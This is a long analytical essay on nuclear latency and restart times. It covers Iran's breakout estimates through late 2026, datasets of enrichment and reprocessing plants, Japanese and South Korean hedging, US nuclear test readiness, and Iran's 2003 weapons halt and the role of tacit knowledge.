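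By May 2026 the United States and Israel had fought a second, much larger campaign, but the American estimate was still nine months to a year. The sources in the Miami Herald story attributed this partly to the choice of targets. American forces had concentrated on Iran's conventional military, leadership and arms industry. Israel had hit several nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March, but the first campaign had left few major nuclear targets that either country could destroy easily and safely.

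The larger reason is that nearly all the enrichment work on the stockpile is already done. As far as Brewer knew, Iran still had the whole stockpile, probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Attacks on air defenses and missile factories do not change how much enrichment work is left.

Time had not shortened the estimate either, because Iran had apparently not started rebuilding. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the first strikes.

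Some people thought the estimate should have changed anyway. Rubio argued that with weaker air defenses, Iran could no longer protect its nuclear sites during a rush to a weapon. That is a reason to think such an attempt would fail, but it doesn't affect how long one would take. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, raised an objection that bears more directly on the time. He said that killing leading scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

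Removing or diluting the uranium would have changed the estimate more. Albright told The Jerusalem Post that if Iran diluted its stock to 3.67 percent, it would need four or five months to enrich it again with 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges, or about a month if it diluted the stock only to 20 percent. Both times are presumably for enough uranium for one bomb. Starting from 60 percent, the same centrifuges would need about six days, by Iran Watch's figures. US officials considered sending ground troops to seize the uranium at Isfahan, and they also tried negotiation. A June 2026 deal called for Iran to dilute the uranium, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but an Iranian deputy foreign minister immediately said such questions would wait for a final agreement and an end to sanctions.

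### The position at the end of 2026

No final agreement followed. By late August, Trump was saying the United States was not negotiating with Iran and did not want to, as Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*. In November, Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

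The figure of 440.9 kilograms is old, though officials and newspapers still quote it as current. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out that the IAEA's report dates it to June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began, and that the agency cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location. The slightly lower figure of about 408 kilograms comes from the agency's count four weeks earlier. IAEA guidelines call for a check on such material every month, and by November 2026 the agency had missed about seventeen. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Bushehr burns low-enriched Russian fuel and is unrelated to this stock.

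The uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan is a second unknown. The IAEA had planned to visit it on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in the tunnel network there, but the agency has not been able to confirm this. In its report of November 13, 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned". Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the same tunnels. If the diplomats are right, Iran may have this uranium close to a hall meant for centrifuges, with both out of reach of inspectors and possibly of bombs. It is not publicly known whether the hall contains any centrifuges.

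News since then has added to the uncertainty. Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that on December 7 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said there were no IAEA inspectors in the country, that the country's leader had not authorized talks, and that Iranian expertise would make it possible to rebuild the damaged sites. Press TV is Iranian state television, and Eslami has an obvious interest in sounding confident. A day later, International Business Times' *Iran is Refusing to Engage in Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported that Albright's institute had drawn attention to an underground site at Behjatabad that Iran was building unusually fast. It lies midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that was not yet operating by mid-2026. The institute said Behjatabad's purpose was unclear and might be military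 but not nuclear.

### Ability without a decision

Grossi has objected to making such estimates at all. According to KION, a California television station, he said in the June 2025 interview that "this hourglass approach" to weapons of mass destruction was "not a good idea", then gave the widely repeated estimate of a few months. In March 2026 he was still "very skeptical about these metrics, days, minutes, months", according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"*.

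*The 12-Day War Digestif, Part 1*, a post on the military blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, makes a fuller version of the complaint. It accepts that many of the timetables are probably accurate on their own assumptions, but objects to how people use them. Advocates of bombing cited a short breakout time before the strikes, and advocates of diplomacy cited one afterwards. Both assumed it would be too late to act once Iran had enough uranium for one bomb. But even if Iran built ten warheads and spread them in pairs over five missile bases, an Israeli attack could destroy four of the bases. If one of the two remaining missiles then failed, only one warhead would be left to get past Israel's missile defenses, and the retaliation for firing it would end the Iranian government. Iranian leaders who see this might well prefer a slower program that they could hide and protect, so the time needed for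 the fastest route would be a poor guide to what they will do.

The fastest route also depends on nobody interfering. Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran's program thoroughly enough to find and kill its senior scientists, so anyone in Tehran planning a secret restart would have to expect to be discovered. Iran's competence is also unproven, since it has never made weapons-grade uranium or tested a bomb.

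Focusing on the single number can also distort a negotiation. Witkoff complained that Iran's proposal to enrich uranium to 20 percent would "peel off two months from the enrichment cycle". Davenport could not tell where the two months came from, and objected that Witkoff had ignored Iran's offer not to accumulate enriched uranium gas. If Iran keeps little or no uranium enriched to 20 percent, the permitted enrichment level matters much less.

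Such estimates are also hard to prove wrong. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of Israel's parliament, said that Iran was three to five years from a nuclear weapon. This was badly wrong as a forecast, but no later event could show whether it was right as an estimate of how long Iran would have needed with an all-out effort.

It is reasonable for planners to use the shortest time in which things could go wrong, because they have to decide how often to inspect and how quickly they must be able to act. Intentions are a weak basis for such plans because they can change suddenly. In 2025, US intelligence agencies were reassured that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not reauthorized the weapons program suspended in 2003. After the strikes of February 28, 2026 killed him, any judgment that depended on his decisions had to be made again, but the estimate of what Iran could do with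 its uranium still held. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said in Scientific American that Iran cannot get nuclear weapons quickly now, but that an extremist could take charge and press ahead.

The answer works for a worst-case estimate whose author has stated its limits. Iran Watch's tables list the number of machines, the starting material and the work left out, so a planner who thinks that Iran has 500 hidden centrifuges and not 1,044 can roughly double the time. Witkoff gave his estimate of a week without such conditions, and viewers had no way to know that it left out the installation of the cascades. Excessive pessimism is also harmful, because a government that believes it has a week will see few choices besides force, as Senator Menendez had warned in 2014. If it believed it had nine months, it could try other things first.

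### What an estimate has to state

Anyone who publishes a resumption time should therefore name the end point, list the assumptions about what survives and who can reach it, and give both a range and the date of the last independently verified inventory. None of the six figures in the table above was published with all four. A complete statement for Iran at the end of 2026 might read as follows.

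Once it decided to, Iran would need one to three months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb to 90 percent, if it can recover its 60 percent enriched uranium and has about 1,500 working advanced centrifuges to install. Without that uranium it would need at least six to twelve months, and several years if it had lost nearly all its enriched uranium and centrifuges. A finished weapon would take longer than the material in each case. In May 2026, US intelligence estimated that a weapon would take nine months to a year. The IAEA last had a verified basis for its figures in June 2025. These estimates assume that Iran has not already begun in secret, and that assumption becomes harder to rely on the longer inspectors stay away.

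## Latent capacity as by-product, hedge or declared readiness

Breakout time is calculated from only part of what a halted nuclear program keeps. Nuclear latency, a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons it does not have, also includes the people who would design the bomb, the workshops that would make it and any plutonium the country holds.

Breakout time and latent capacity can change separately. The bombing of June 2025 lengthened Iran's breakout time but left its engineers' knowledge in place. The usual formula could not produce a breakout time for a country with a store of plutonium and no centrifuges, though that country might be close to a bomb.

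### Counting plants

Latency has no natural unit, and published counts of the countries with nuclear latency vary widely. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) found estimates ranging from 69 countries, if any civil nuclear program is enough, down to five, if only large fuel plants in countries without the bomb qualify. Political scientists had mostly measured latency by adding up signs of industrial strength, such as steel production, nitric acid output and the supply of metallurgists. One such index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make the material for a bomb.

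Fuhrmann and Tkach counted the plants that could enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel, which means chemically separating the plutonium from it. They chose these plants because obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb. They searched the records of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor. They listed a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and wanted five sources before concluding that a country had never tried to build one.

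The dataset covers 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Only 10 of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. For each plant, the dataset records when it was built and operated, its size, its method, any foreign help, any international inspection, and whether it had a military purpose or began in secret. Fuhrmann has since posted a version, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, that lists 253 plants.

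A count of plants misses undiscovered ones and does not measure stored material or skill in designing weapons. It can also group together countries with very different capabilities. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted a country as latent if it had one plant in operation, so Yugoslavia, which could separate only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, qualified alongside Japan. They noted that other researchers could set a stricter rule.

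The words "in operation" are a bigger problem for studying halts, because a country that switched off its only plant would stop counting as latent even if the machines, staff and uranium were all still there. The IAEA's *About Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes a database that handles this better, with separate entries for plants on standby, shut down and decommissioned, but the database covers only civilian plants.

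Fuhrmann and Tkach also used their count to test whether latency protects a country. They compared pairs of countries year by year from 1945 to 2000 and found that a latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to become the target of a military dispute. An attacker might hold back for fear of pushing its victim into building the bomb. But the result is a correlation, and they called their findings "far from definitive". And Israel bombed unfinished programs in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 because of what they might become.

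Later work has made the claim more conditional. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argued in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) that latency can bring a country outside pressure as well as advantages. Tristan Volpe argued in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a moderate amount gives the most bargaining power, because a government needs enough to credibly threaten to build a bomb, but not so much that it cannot credibly promise not to. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann concluded that latency deters best when a government visibly holds back from a weapons program. Iran was attacked in 2025 despite a breakout time of less than a week, which fits these accounts better than a simple deterrent effect.

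If latency can bring influence without a bomb, some governments will want it for its own sake. Others acquire it while doing something else.

### Japan's plutonium and South Korea's secret research

On Japan's official account, its bomb-making capacity is a by-product of making electricity. The country has little domestic fuel and long ago decided to recover plutonium from spent reactor fuel and reuse it. It also built a plant to enrich uranium for its reactors. Reprocessing produced plutonium much faster than Japan's reactors could use it, and by Japan's own figures it had about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, a little under nine of them at home and the rest in Britain and France. At the 8 kilograms per bomb that the IAEA uses for planning inspections, the domestic stock alone would be enough for about a thousand bombs. Japan has no known weapons program, and IAEA inspectors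 monitor its plants.

Hedging means deliberately keeping latent capacity to preserve the option of using it. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used the idea to help explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states predicted in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had reversed course or held back, and some had hedged, stopping short of a bomb while keeping the ability to build one. Levite gave the United States most of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers small, by creating a political climate that discouraged others.

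South Korea's conduct looks like hedging. It ended an active weapons program in the mid-1970s, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but some secret weapons research continued into the late 1980s. Power reactors don't require such research, so the need for electricity cannot explain it.

Japan is harder to classify than the official account suggests. A 1969 internal Foreign Ministry paper, since made public, recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Fuhrmann and Tkach accept that Japan may have built its plants partly to keep the option open, but they coded the plants as civilian because Japan had no weapons program for them to serve. A plant can be both a by-product and a hedge, and officials in the same government may value it for different reasons.

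Governments can hedge against a cut in fuel supplies as well as against war. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, countries are considering their own enrichment plants for this reason. Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Centrifuges installed to secure fuel could also serve a bomb program.

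### A halt with an order to stay ready

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear test explosions between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada, and then stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) traces the halt to a law that Congress passed in 1992. The law barred underground tests after September 30, 1996, unless another country tested after that date. Several countries have, so the ban no longer applies, but successive presidents have continued the moratorium voluntarily. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a new defense bill would end the moratorium through this exception, but the exception was already in the 1992 law.

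In 1993 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy, which builds and tests American warheads, to stay able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. The US government ordered both the halt in testing and the upkeep of the means to resume it, and told Congress so. Japan's government, by contrast, never said that its reprocessing plants were meant to make a bomb possible.

How long a restart would take depends on the kind of test. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011), a report to Congress, gives these times from the president's order:

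| Purpose of the test | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A very simple test for political purposes | 6 to 10 months |
| A fully instrumented test to resolve a problem with an existing weapon | 24 to 36 months |
| A test to develop a new kind of weapon | Up to 60 months |

All these times are for a single test. The department did not have the capacity to resume the continuous testing it had done before 1992, and did not plan to acquire that capacity.

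The most recent policy on test readiness is less demanding than the original. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2022 Biden administration memorandum requires the ability to test an existing weapon "within 36 months" and with limited instruments. *50 USC 2528a* had required a readiness period of no more than 18 months from October 2006. The department reported that it had reached a "solid" 24 months by then, with a shorter period possible for a simple test. Its readiness budget peaked that year, and it has had no separate budget for readiness since 2010.

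### What it would take to fire one shot

People are the scarcest part. A 2006 review identified 411 positions that an underground test would require. By 2011, 59 were vacant, including project manager at the site's main contractor. That contractor had filled 155 of its 181 positions with only 128 people, since a veteran of earlier tests could be qualified for several. There was no funded program to train replacements. The department added that it could not fully evaluate the competence of replacements once they were trained, presumably because only a test would show it.

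To fill the gap, the department relied partly on a "Retiree Corps" of about 74 former employees, though by 2011 it was worried about their health and their unfamiliarity with current safety rules. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the department's weapons program, also paired experienced scientists with others too young to have taken part in the last test. That test was in 1992, so someone who was 30 at the time is now 64.

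Current staff get some practice from subcritical experiments, which require much of the same mining, handling and measuring as a nuclear test. These experiments use plutonium and high explosives deep underground but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the moratorium allows them. The United States had carried out 34 by May 2024. The main purpose of the experiments is to check on aging weapons without exploding any, and the department called the benefit to readiness secondary.

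The equipment in 2011 was in better order than the staffing, though some of it could not be replaced. The site had three special cranes for lowering a bomb and its instruments down a shaft. They were at least 27 years old, and two could not lift the package for a complex test, but the manufacturer had found all three in good overall condition. A rig for drilling very wide, deep and straight holes had been in storage since the mid-1990s. Private firms no longer did such drilling, though most of the site's specialists thought there were already enough holes. The cable for carrying data to the surface was no longer made, and the stock would last for one test if workers discarded the top two layers on the spools. The camera for inspecting the hole was on loan to the Atomic Testing Museum in Las Vegas, which had agreed to return it if needed.

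There is good reason to doubt the official periods. Even when it was testing continuously, the department normally took about 18 months to prepare a test that would yield technical data. A 24-month period would therefore mean that a halt of several decades and the loss of most experienced staff added only about six months.

The department itself disclosed that its estimates had held steady or improved since 2009, but "not due to any actual improvement" in equipment or preparation. A task force that included the directors of the three weapons laboratories had changed the assumptions. It assumed that a president would order a test only in a national emergency, would waive most of the safety and environmental laws, and would find whatever money was necessary. Removing the legal delays from the estimate made the time needed to test look shorter.

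Those delays are large. A 2012 National Academies study concluded that the timing of a test would depend more on complying with safety and environmental rules than on the technical work. Many of the rules did not exist in 1992, so nobody has prepared a test under them. The task force's assumption has some basis, because a president can declare an emergency and waive the rules, and Exchange Monitor, a trade publication, notes that the department's later plans assume the same. But the task force's estimate applies only if the president is willing to do that.

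The shortest figure has been the most disputed. Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada* reports that Drew Walter, a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear matters, said a test with minimal instruments would take "months". The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) puts the preparation at more than six months. A treaty with Moscow that limits the size of underground tests requires 200 days' notice (about six and a half months). The United States could therefore meet the lower end of the 6-to-10-month range only if it ignored the treaty or gave notice before the order to test.

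### The order of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", citing the testing programs of other countries. The order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and does it all the time by non-explosive means. Listeners disagreed about whether the president meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the matter, and in mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not say what policy change, if any, would follow.

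Members of Congress raised testing policy at hearings in April and May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Some wanted to shorten the path to a test. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* reports that several Republican Senate offices had considered a measure to improve readiness for extremely low-yield explosions, but the committee took up no amendments on testing.

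Others wanted to lengthen the resumption time. Vasquez's (2026) *Amendment to H.R. 8800* would forbid any underground test that Congress had not specifically authorized. Another proposal, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, would require the president to give 180 days' notice and then obtain a joint resolution of approval. Either measure would add months to the resumption time if the president obeyed it, but would leave all the equipment in place.

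On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground space muffles the shock, and that China is alleged to conduct such tests in secret. By early December 2026, there was no public report of an American nuclear explosion.

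Those thirteen months do not test the readiness estimates, because outsiders cannot tell whether the president has decided to carry out an explosive test. If the president's announcement was a decision to carry out the simplest kind of test, the 6-to-10-month period ended at the end of August 2026 and the estimate was too optimistic. If it was a decision to carry out a fully instrumented test, the period ends between October 2027 and October 2028. If it was not a decision to explode anything, no period has begun. Defense Daily's *NNSA's Williams* quotes Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, as saying that "the president will make all of these decisions".

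### Judging purpose from outside

Declared readiness is usually the easiest purpose to recognize, because the government announces it. Telling a by-product from a hedge is much harder. Whether the purpose should affect the verdict on a halt is a separate question, but anyone who thinks it should needs a way to determine the purpose.

Spending on upkeep is most informative when the asset has only one use, as with a rig for drilling bomb shafts. General budgets are far less informative. NNSA asked for $4.57 billion for weapons research, technology and engineering in 2027, 38 percent more than in 2026, but that money pays for maintaining existing warheads as well as the skills a test would need. Construction at the Nevada site is just as ambiguous. Susie Lee, a Nevada congresswoman, said that projects there, including a new access shaft, would support the assessment of the stockpile and preserve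 access to "underground test facilities" (Defense Daily, 2026). A foreign analyst would see the new shaft in satellite pictures but not its purpose.

Exercises have a similar weakness. Subcritical experiments keep a test team in practice whether or not anyone intends a nuclear test, and from a distance they can be hard to distinguish from very small nuclear explosions. Since 2019 the US State Department has accused Russia of conducting such explosions. Russian analysts watching activity in Nevada could suspect the United States of the same.

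Civilian use is a better guide. John Carlson, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2015, listed signs that a civilian program may be a hedge, including making or storing far more material than reactors need, involving the military, buying on the black market, and developing parts that only a bomb requires, such as specially shaped explosives. Japan's plutonium stock clearly fits the first sign, but there is no public evidence of the other three. Even the surplus has an innocent explanation, which is that reactors meant to burn the plutonium did not do so.

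Secrecy may be the strongest sign. Of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and they judged that all 21 arguably had a weapons program. Purely civilian plants tended to be public from the start. South Korea's hidden research is therefore more telling than Japan's tonnes of declared plutonium. But secrecy helps an observer only after it has been uncovered, and an open program can still be a hedge.

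Official statements can identify a purpose, but only as of the date they are made. In 2011 the Department of Energy told Congress that the United States did not plan to test again unless an unforeseen problem appeared in its weapons, and that it otherwise maintained readiness to respond to another country's test. By 2020, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, officials in the first Trump administration had discussed a test, and some supporters thought one would help in negotiations with Russia and China. The test equipment had not changed, but some people now saw it as a source of leverage, which is much closer to hedging.

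Better access would help with all of this, but even official watchdogs often lack it. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the federal board overseeing safety at the Nevada site could not get unredacted reports, operational databases or schedules of highly hazardous activities. A foreign government can expect to see less, although *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits with China. Declarations of civilian plutonium, which would show who is storing more than they use, also have gaps. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China stopped making them in 2016, and the United States and Britain had not submitted their 2023 figures by March 2025.

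## What people and records preserve: Iran's weapons halt of 2003

The United States openly kept its test staff and equipment, under orders to stay ready. Iran halted its weapons work in secret in 2003 and denies that it ever did any. The halt preserved mainly people and documents, so the case helps show how useful these are to an organization that has given up much of its plant.

### The order to stop

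The Amad Plan was a secret Iranian effort to develop nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) traces its origins to a research center in the late 1980s. By the early 2000s, the Amad Plan had brought this work together under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who later led its successors. According to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), Iranian documents show that the plan had a budget and official approval to make five weapons and carry out an underground test.

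In August 2002 a dissident group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not disclosed. By the following summer IAEA inspectors were pressing for access to more sites, and American troops had taken Baghdad. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate with the inspectors. Late that year, according to the IAEA, senior Iranian officials also ordered a halt to the Amad Plan.

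Staff stayed on after the order to write up what their projects had achieved. They then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the work. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, add that between late 2003 and mid-2004 Iran razed about half a dozen buildings at the old research center and built a sports complex there. The records alone do not prove that Iran meant to resume. A government that wanted to keep that option would write up the work before clearing the sites, but engineers on any large project may also write up their results when it ends.

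### What American intelligence concluded in 2007

In 2005 US intelligence agencies had assessed with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. New information reached them in the first half of 2007, and they went back over all their evidence, checking whether Iran might have planted the new material. In November they completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal statement of the agencies' joint view, and the White House published its main judgments in December. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reprints them with the agencies' confidence in each:

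| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iranian military bodies were working to develop nuclear weapons until fall 2003 | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The halt covered the entire weapons program | Only moderate, according to the Department of Energy and the council that produced the estimate |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
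| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| Iran had the capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually if it decided to | High |

The estimate warned that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong. Moderate confidence meant that the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but was not good enough or corroborated enough to support higher confidence.

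A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and related work, and any secret uranium conversion and enrichment. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. In most of the public argument, people overlooked both the footnote and the judgment that Iran was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

The halt did not change the agencies' judgment that Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, called uranium production the program's "pacing element," the part that determined how soon Iran could have a bomb. If designing a weapon took less time than enriching the uranium, Iran could pause the design work for years without delaying its first bomb.

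The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international pressure and said they could not tell whether Iran would maintain it. Critics replied that the pressure might fade, since by 2008 American forces were occupied in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also asked how long the agencies would take to notice a restart if they had taken four years to notice the halt. According to Treverton, the council that produced the estimate was not sure it would detect a restart quickly. Slow detection would use up part of the response window, however long the resumption time.

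### The IAEA's verdict and the seized archive

In December 2015, the IAEA assessed that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities continued afterward, though not as part of such an effort. These included computer modeling between 2005 and 2009, which the agency called "incomplete and fragmented". In its view, none of the work before or after the halt had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills and capabilities. It had "no credible indications" of weapons-related activity after 2009.

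The agency described the limits of its evidence, though it did not grade its confidence as the Americans had. It said that Iran's extensive demolition and rebuilding at one suspect military site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. Iran denied that the Amad Plan had existed, though it confirmed much of the agency's information about the organizations involved. IAEA staff visited two workshops named in documents about the weapons effort. Both were still operating in 2015, and their capabilities matched those described in the documents.

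Many of the people had stayed together too. Albright and colleagues report that Fakhrizadeh moved from the Amad Plan to a new section of the defense ministry, became head of a technical university in Tehran in 2008, and by February 2011 had moved to the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials). An Iranian document lists several SPND leaders who are known or suspected to have worked on Amad. The list shows that Iran kept their skills available but not what work they did, since a defense research body could employ them for many purposes besides nuclear weapons.

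In early 2018 Israeli agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files on the weapons effort from a warehouse near Tehran. Israeli officials estimated that this was a fifth of the archive. They said Iran had organized the material in 2015 and 2016, around the time the nuclear deal was being completed. Hundreds of indexed binders were stored in shipping containers on flatbed trailers, ready to move at once. Arnold and colleagues thought this suggested that Iran wanted at least the option of returning to weapons work.

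These six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center had seen only a selection of documents at a briefing in Israel. None of them read Persian or was an expert in authentication. They found the case that the archive was real "convincing" but said they could not be certain. Iran called it "laughably absurd" to suppose it would leave sensitive papers in "some random warehouse".

Assuming the archive is real, the researchers concluded that the IAEA had underestimated Amad's progress. By the time of the halt, Iran had apparently completed a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it, though it had hardly any centrifuges running to enrich uranium. The researchers also concluded that, despite the halt order, the program's leaders had chosen to continue some research to fill technical gaps, openly where there was a plausible civilian reason and secretly where there was none. Most of the documents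 end in the mid-2000s, so they do not show how long this continued.

Iran may have kept equipment as well. In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, said that a second warehouse held equipment and material left over from the weapons program. Satellite images show that Iran had removed a large amount of material from the site in the preceding months, but Iran denied ever storing such equipment. The Harvard researchers saw no further evidence.

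### Stopped or dispersed

On one reading of this history, the program stopped. The United States reached this judgment in 2007, and senior US officials repeated it through early 2012. The IAEA's findings mostly support it, since the agency saw only scattered work after 2003 and had no information on attempts to buy weapons-related items after 2007.

Albright and colleagues argue that Iran dispersed the program and stored what it had learned. They cite minutes of meetings in August and September 2003 about dividing the work into open and secret parts. One defense ministry official told the others that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease". Under a proposal in another document, new university centers would have no formal link to the weapons project, but their supervisor would be chosen in coordination with the project's head. In October Fakhrizadeh wrote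 that the aim was "to announce the closure of Project Amad" and to continue special activities as scientific development. Albright and colleagues also report that British, French, German and Israeli officials had long believed that the work went on at a reduced scale.

The minutes are weaker evidence than they seem because they record what officials planned in 2003 but not what their staff did over the next decade, and because Israel supplied the translation without the Persian original. Albright and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that the program ever fully halted, but add that the archive does not settle the program's current status.

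Outside Iran, both sides accept that Iran had an organized effort before the end of 2003, closed it down in that form, did some relevant work afterward, and kept the ability to resume weapons work. Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as the program. The halt was nearly complete if the order covered only the Amad Plan as an organization, but partial if it covered all research useful for a weapon. The minutes suggest that the people carrying out the order only ever meant the halt to be partial in that broader sense.

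The difference between the readings that matters for resumption time is how much practice the staff had after 2003. A team that kept working on parts of the problem would have maintained its skills and perhaps filled some of the gaps, while people who moved entirely to other work would have had to rely on old records and memory.

### Why documents do not replace people

Some of what a weapons team knows is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and documents do not fully convey. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. They studied the history of nuclear programs and interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. They set out the full argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*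 (1995).

Their first piece of evidence is that some of the best physicists in the world badly misjudged the work. Many people involved in the wartime American project thought that once they had the uranium or plutonium, making a bomb would be easy. The original staffing plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, which MacKenzie gives in *Knowing Machines*, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physics had been fairly well understood at the start, and most of the extra people were needed for engineering problems that the planners had overlooked or thought simple.

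Later attempts to copy the American bomb are a more direct test of what documents can do. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but it took four years to reproduce the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Neither comparison isolates the effect of missing skills, because both countries had to make their own plutonium, and the Soviet economy had been devastated by war. But Mackenzie and Spinardi argue that even with Fuchs's description, the Soviet designers had to solve many practical problems again.

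Weapons designers still needed experience in the 1990s, even with computers. American designers used programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted in the interviews that these did not replace human judgment. The United States then had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired.

This kind of knowledge decays in several ways. Skill is lost when experienced people die or retire without training successors. A team that breaks up can lose some of its ability while every member is still alive, because building a weapon takes a large organization of specialists and no one person knows how to do all of it. Judgment may also get worse without anyone noticing. Older designers told the two researchers that during the voluntary halt in American testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their computer predictions more because they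 had no tests to check them against. One added that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A restarted team may therefore overestimate what it can do.

A 2007 planning paper attributed to an Iranian physics institute said the best way to staff certain calculations was to hire people who had done such calculations before. Albright and colleagues obtained the paper from *The Times* of London. If the paper is genuine, Iran's planners still preferred the people who had done the work to newcomers who could read about it, four years after the Amad staff had written it up.

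MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapon design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. People could develop them again, but would have to repeat much of the original learning. MacKenzie likens the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a restart but doesn't prevent it. He expected that after a long enough break, rebuilding an arsenal would take considerable effort even for a country with detailed records, and thought intelligence agencies might discover the attempt before it succeeded. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) also argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as tacit knowledge erodes and the institutions and materials that sustain a weapons program are dismantled.

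### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate his thesis. Anyone starting again would know that the task was possible, which the first designers did not, and could concentrate on methods known to work. They could also draw on skills from nuclear power or conventional weapons work. And a country that wanted only a crude device might avoid much of the long development of earlier programs. Nobody is known to have tried this route from start to finish, so he leaves open whether it would work.

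Treverton raises a further objection from the intelligence world. He faults the published judgments of 2007 for not explaining that the supply of bomb material would determine how quickly Iran could build a bomb, and he calls weapon design a "well-understood engineering chore". The American estimate before the 2025 strikes, three to six months to a bomb, reflected a similar view. That is far shorter than the years of delay that MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute to the need for tacit knowledge in the Soviet and British programs.

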